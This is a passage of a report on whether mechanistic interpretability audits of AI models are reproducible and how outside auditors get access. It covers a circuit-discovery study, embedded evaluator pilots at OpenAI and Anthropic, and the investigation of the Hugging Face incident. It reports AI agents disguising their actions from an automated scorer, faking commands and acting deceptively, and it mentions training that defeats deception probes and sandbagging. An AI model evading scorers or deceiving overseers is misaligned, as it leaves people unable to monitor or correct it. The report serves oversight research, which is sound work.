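At a tolerance of 20%, this threshold would require eight of the ten auditors to agree, but it would allow more than 20% of pairs to disagree. If the other two auditors agreed on a different statement, 16 of the 45 pairs would disagree, which is a flip rate of 36%.

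### 15,840 analyses of one model

Mahale tested circuit discovery on GPT-2 small. Circuit discovery is the search for the circuit that produces a behaviour, and in this study a circuit is a subset of the 32,491 connections among the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. The task, which Munigety also used, was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

To find a circuit, an analyst must choose how to score each connection, what to substitute for the activations left out of the circuit, how to alter the prompts used for comparison, how to judge the result, and how strict a threshold to set. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run. The plan included two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

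The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a developer might file under Annex IV. Each statement gave the layers where the circuit was concentrated and how widely it was spread.

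Two analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. The two contradict each other, so a regulator who received both would not know where in the model the behaviour arises. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

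Mahale also generated statements for people affected by a decision, based mainly on which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest version, which allowed only two statements, two analyses gave different ones 39.5% of the time. The more common statement appeared 73% of the time, which fails to meet even the loosest threshold.

An obvious remedy is to make every auditor use the same setting for the most important choice, but no single choice is important enough:

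| Setting that all analysts share | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure used to judge the circuit | 59.4% |
| What replaces the omitted activations | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| How the comparison prompts are altered | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

A standards body could also easily standardise the wrong settings. Most of the variation in circuit size (79%) came from the combination of what replaced the omitted activations and how the prompts were altered. The measure used to judge the circuit accounted for less than 1%, yet it had the largest effect on the final statement. A body that compared only the circuits, and not the statements derived from them, would probably have standardised the other two settings instead.

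### Is the disagreement really that large?

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same sizes. Circuit discovery therefore does find something in the model. But these averages hide large differences between sizes, as a few of them show:

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate for random connections |
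|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random sets of 1,000 or more connections touch every part of the network, so they always lead to the same statement. They would pass Mahale's filing threshold with perfect agreement, although they are no evidence of how the model does the task. A standard must therefore require both agreement and evidence that random sets would not have agreed just as well.

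This problem also affects Mahale's main result. Every analysis that used a circuit of 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, and the counts imply that these make up about 87% of the analyses behind the most common statement. Without them, the most common statement would be the opposite one, about the late layers, which 44% of the remaining analyses gave.

A third of the analyses produced circuits of only ten connections, which got only about half the examples right. A careful auditor might refuse to file a circuit that weak, so some of the settings may be less defensible than their use in published work suggests. But excluding weak circuits wouldn't end the disagreement. Larger circuits did the task better, yet the flip rate was still 51% at 1,000 connections and 57% at 2,000.

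Circuits with different structures can describe the same computation, as in work by Bayat Makou and colleagues that Mahale cites, but Mahale's own circuits do not appear to. Equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Mahale's matched on 60% of examples, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

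The flip rate also treats every combination of settings as equally likely. Real auditors would probably favour a few popular combinations and agree more often than the study suggests. But Mahale could try only the options in one software library, and auditors with other tools would have more ways to disagree.

The study's most serious limitation is that it covers one small, old model and one artificial task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m, a similarly sized model from another family. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower for a large model.

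The study also tested circuits rather than features. Auditors might agree more often about features, because a statement such as "the model relies on age" doesn't depend on which layers are involved. But they would also have to choose a dictionary, and its features depend partly on the random seed used to train it. Someone would have to repeat Mahale's experiment with features to find out which effect is larger.

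### A call for shared guidelines

Researchers have disagreed about circuits outside such experiments too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

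Lan and colleagues called for a shared reviewing system in a June 2026 paper. Researchers would use an online platform to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a normal paper. They would then debate which practices had proved useful and turn those into guidelines for auditors. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

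Their first example guidelines are fairly basic. Researchers should run a method on a random model to check that it finds less there, follow a probe with an intervention, and report cases where the method failed. Someone who claims that a dictionary feature represents a concept should check how many examples of the concept activate it, because absorption can make the feature miss some. These checks would have caught several of the problems described earlier.

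Other fields have benefited from similar rules. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum information researchers must report for others to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines are needed even when steering a model produces the behaviour an engineer wants, because someone still has to define success, and a benchmark can omit the cases that matter in a hospital or a bank. To avoid stifling a young field, they say, the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

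The platform is still a proposal, and it would need many active users to succeed. Continually revised guidelines also suit researchers better than regulators. A developer that prepares its documentation in 2027 needs to know which version an authority will apply, so regulators would have to adopt dated versions. Guidelines like these would mainly help catch careless work, and they wouldn't have prevented most of the disagreement in Mahale's study, where every analysis used published methods.

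### What a standard would have to fix in advance

A standard that fixed every setting would make auditors agree, but they might agree on a mistake. If it named a single dictionary and that dictionary had no feature for age, every auditor would report that the hiring model doesn't use age. It would be better to fix the question and the criteria, and to require auditors to try a range of methods. Before anyone examined the model, the standard would have to settle at least the following:

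1. **The claim.** It must be specific enough to be false, for example that removing information about age from the activations changes the interview rate of older applicants by less than one percentage point. There must also be a fixed rule for turning results into the claim, as in Mahale's study.
2. **The model and the inputs.** The evidence should apply to one version of the model, including any edits. The test applications need realistic details, because Karvonen and Marks found that biases could be almost invisible without them.
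3. **The range of methods.** Auditors should know which kinds of dictionaries, probes or neurons to try, how to select features, and how strongly to ablate or steer them.
4. **The comparisons.** An intervention on a feature needs to be compared with random interventions of the same size. Auditors should also try the whole procedure on sound models and on test models with the fault, to measure its false alarm and detection rates.
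5. **The treatment of empty results.** More than half of Mahale's analyses produced no circuit, and the flip rate leaves them out. If "no circuit" had counted as a result, it would have been the commonest one, at 52%.
6. **The level of agreement.** Auditors should know how many analyses must support the claim, and what happens when some contradict it.

The last item is harder than Mahale's threshold suggests. Suppose the standard requires three dictionaries, two ways of selecting features, two ways of ablating them and two sets of applications, which makes 24 analyses. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 20 must agree. If the eight analyses that use the third dictionary show reliance on age and the other 16 do not, agreement is only 67% and the claim of no reliance fails.

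But if only three analyses found reliance on age, agreement would be 88% and the developer could file the claim that the model doesn't use age, even though the three might be right. They might have used the only feature that captures how the model represents age, and one sound demonstration of a fault outweighs many failures to find it. Majority agreement is a reasonable test for a claim about how a model works, but a poor one for a claim that a fault is absent. For claims that a fault is absent, the standard should require auditors to follow up every positive result, for example by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

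## Who can get inside a commercial model to audit it?

Anyone who can query a hiring model can give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Ablating the model's feature for age requires access to its activations. A hospital or bank that rents a commercial model through an API normally gets only the answers. In the 2025 auditing game, the team that never found the cause of the model's odd behaviour had the same limited access. In late 2026 two leading developers began letting a few outside organisations work inside their companies, but nearly all the evidence they have used so far is text.

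### What each level of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguished several kinds of access:

- With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word.
- White-box access lets the auditor read and change activations, calculate gradients and train the model further.
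- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

They argued that outputs can show that a model fails but seldom why, and that white-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. Gradients, for example, indicate how to change an input to make a bad answer more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to guess. Further training can bring out a model's hidden abilities, as it did in the sandbagging game. An auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test.

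More access doesn't guarantee a better audit, since AuditBench's agents often did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. But most feature-level methods can't run without it:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Chat and prefilled answers | Queries, plus control over the chat format for prefilling |
| Probes, dictionary features and neurons | Activations from at least one layer |
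| Training a new dictionary | Activations for many thousands or millions of tokens |
| Ablation and steering | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Scoring each feature's part in an answer | Activations and gradients |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations, and normally a copy of the model to train |
| Calculating a feature's effect, or editing permanently | Weights |
| Model comparison | Activations or weights from both models |
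| Tracing a fault to its source | Training data |

Seth and Sankarapu rank access to documents just above queries and below any access to the model's internals. But training data was more useful than features in the auditing game, so that order doesn't hold for every kind of outside-the-box access. Seth and Sankarapu also point out that the deception probes they cite needed weights, activations and separate test data. Independent verifiers have none of these under current laws.

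### What companies fear

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose. They are files, so a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copy. Every outside computer that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Assessors had to get written approval before publishing, and one excerpt protects trade secrets for as long as they remain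 secret.

Feature audits make this problem worse because they can reveal what the company trained on. An auditor works out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most, and those texts may come from the training data. One team in the auditing game found the fictional documents this way. A company that wanted to keep its data secret might let an auditor see how strongly a feature activates but not its top texts, and the auditor would then have to trust the company's labels.

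### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the main argument for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model's final version shortly before release, but a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company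 long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by testing the model. Apollo Research says final-version testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

In October, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, another evaluator. OpenAI announced its own pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below draws on OpenAI's descriptions, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

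| Assessor | What it will assess | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
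| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture faults such as deception | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Of the four assessors, only Goodfire appears to have the job of analysing internals, so it is the best placed to read features. But its role also looks the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The other three have the job of assessing OpenAI's models and tests from outside, mostly with text and records.

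The rules on publication differ too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and write two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

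Transluce has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model, so Transluce couldn't tell the public if it found a similar fault in an internal model. It could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

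### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilots. He thinks the work is valuable, that OpenAI chose four good partners, and that nobody forced it to give them access. But he says the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord, an agreement in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. He is more troubled that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, an omission that looks to him like a retreat. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

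Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to report.

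OpenAI replies that it is giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It says embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The critics are right on the narrow question of the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which will be a useful record of where the limits are. A full assessment is due in early 2027.

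However, employee-like access wouldn't be enough for a feature-level audit. Reading internal messages helps an evaluator learn what staff are worried about, but it doesn't provide activations, and many employees probably can't get at the weights either. Broad access also doesn't mean that the public sees the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

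### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The investigation of the July 2026 breach is the best public test of how much outsiders can learn on a company's premises. Before it began, METR had published a list of what investigators need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much of it two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research received:

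| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with over 90% of the agents' relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since causes in training were outside the agreed scope |

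The other 95% or so of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not query it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators' two main sources were the transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. Both are text that the agents produced or received. Henry searched all 91 pages of METR's report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words, so the investigators probably didn't read either model's activations.

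OpenAI also controlled which text the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The visits totaled six days. METR says the larger dataset greatly improved the report, which suggests that a single short visit would not have been enough to support sound conclusions.

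Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, read most of them. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had.

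Internal evidence could have helped answer questions that the transcripts left open. For example, the agents tried to disguise their actions from an automated scorer but made little effort to hide their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. Investigators with the weights could feed a transcript back into HPIM and read its activations at each token. This should work even where agents had faked a command, because the trick hid what the command did but not what the model read or wrote. But investigators would need the model's full context at the time, and many transcripts have small gaps.

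Anthropic read activations when it investigated its own models' break-ins, but the results were inconclusive. In these two cases, outside investigators had only text, while the company had the internal evidence. Encrypting HPIM was a sensible security measure, but it also prevented independent investigators from examining the model. A company could instead keep such a model on an isolated machine where approved investigators could study it.

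### Reading a model without taking it away

Having auditors work on the developer's premises is the best-tested way to give them access without releasing the weights. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI this way in late July and August, and Transluce's staff will work there for six weeks from December on devices that OpenAI provides. This protects the weights well, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and whoever supplies the computers can usually see what the auditors are looking for.

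That matters especially for probes. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. This required either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and a developer always controls the training. An auditor who shows the developer a probe therefore risks making it useless for the next model, even if the developer only wants to fix the fault that the probe found.

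A second approach is a remote tool that runs the model on the company's computers and sends its activations to the auditor. The basic technology exists. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire launched a hosted service called Ember in December 2024 that let customers control a model's features over the internet. Ember worked with open models, so it didn't have to keep their weights secret.

For a closed model, returning raw activations would be less safe than it sounds. Take a neuron in the simple MLP block described at the start, with activation

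a = ReLU(w·h + b)

If the tool returns both h and a, every token on which the neuron is active gives one linear equation for the unknown weights w and offset b. Since h contains 5,120 numbers, there are 5,121 unknowns, and 5,121 independent equations are enough to recover them, apart from rounding errors. If the neuron is active on a tenth of tokens, that takes about 51,000 tokens. The same tokens would work for other neurons in the block. Many current models use a more complicated function, which makes the calculation harder but doesn't remove the risk.

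A safer tool would return only what the audit needs, such as a probe's score, which is one number per token instead of the activation's 5,120. The company would have to limit how many different probes an auditor could run, because 5,120 independent probes on the same token would reveal the whole activation. Steering and ablation reveal less, since the auditor submits a direction and a strength and gets back only the model's answer.

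A third possibility is to run the auditor's code alongside the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The code could read the activations and release only the kinds of results both sides had agreed on in advance. This would hide the probe from the company and the weights from the auditor. Seth and Sankarapu base their proposed pilot on research into such designs. The auditor would still need proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, such as matching digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

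Two other options don't require internal access but provide weaker evidence. For its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran an expensive test of worst-case misuse itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. OpenAI changed some of the method in response, but outside reviewers can't catch a problem in data that the company doesn't share. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs as the closed one and reading the open model's activations. This might show that a conversation concerns hacking, but it would be a poor way to look for a hidden objective, because the smaller model never had the training that gave the closed model its faults.

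### Can a company that sells the tools be the auditor?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's position is more complicated, because it is assessing OpenAI with financial backing from Anthropic, a direct rival. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. That is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it still has reason to please OpenAI as a potential customer or buyer.

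Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI's researchers may learn more from a contractor who works beside them than from an inspector. But a company that uses its own tools to find a fault, helps repair it and then reports that the repair worked is checking its own work. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its tools find important things, which could lead it to exaggerate a weak internal signal. An auditor that depends on the developer's goodwill is more likely to understate what it finds.

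Other assessors besides Goodfire have such interests. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Accenture will receive funding from Anthropic, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors and said payment never depended on the results.

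Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure either. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR took none for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, but writes that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. A legal right of access would relieve this pressure better than any rule about fees, because auditors could return even after publishing something unwelcome.

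Excluding companies like Goodfire would leave auditors without some of the people who know most about reading activations. It would be better for the tool company to take the measurements and for a second organisation to set the criteria and decide what the measurements mean. The second organisation would need enough access to repeat the main results with different software. OpenAI could try this during its pilots by letting METR or Apollo Research examine Goodfire's findings and rerun the most important experiments on the same checkpoints.
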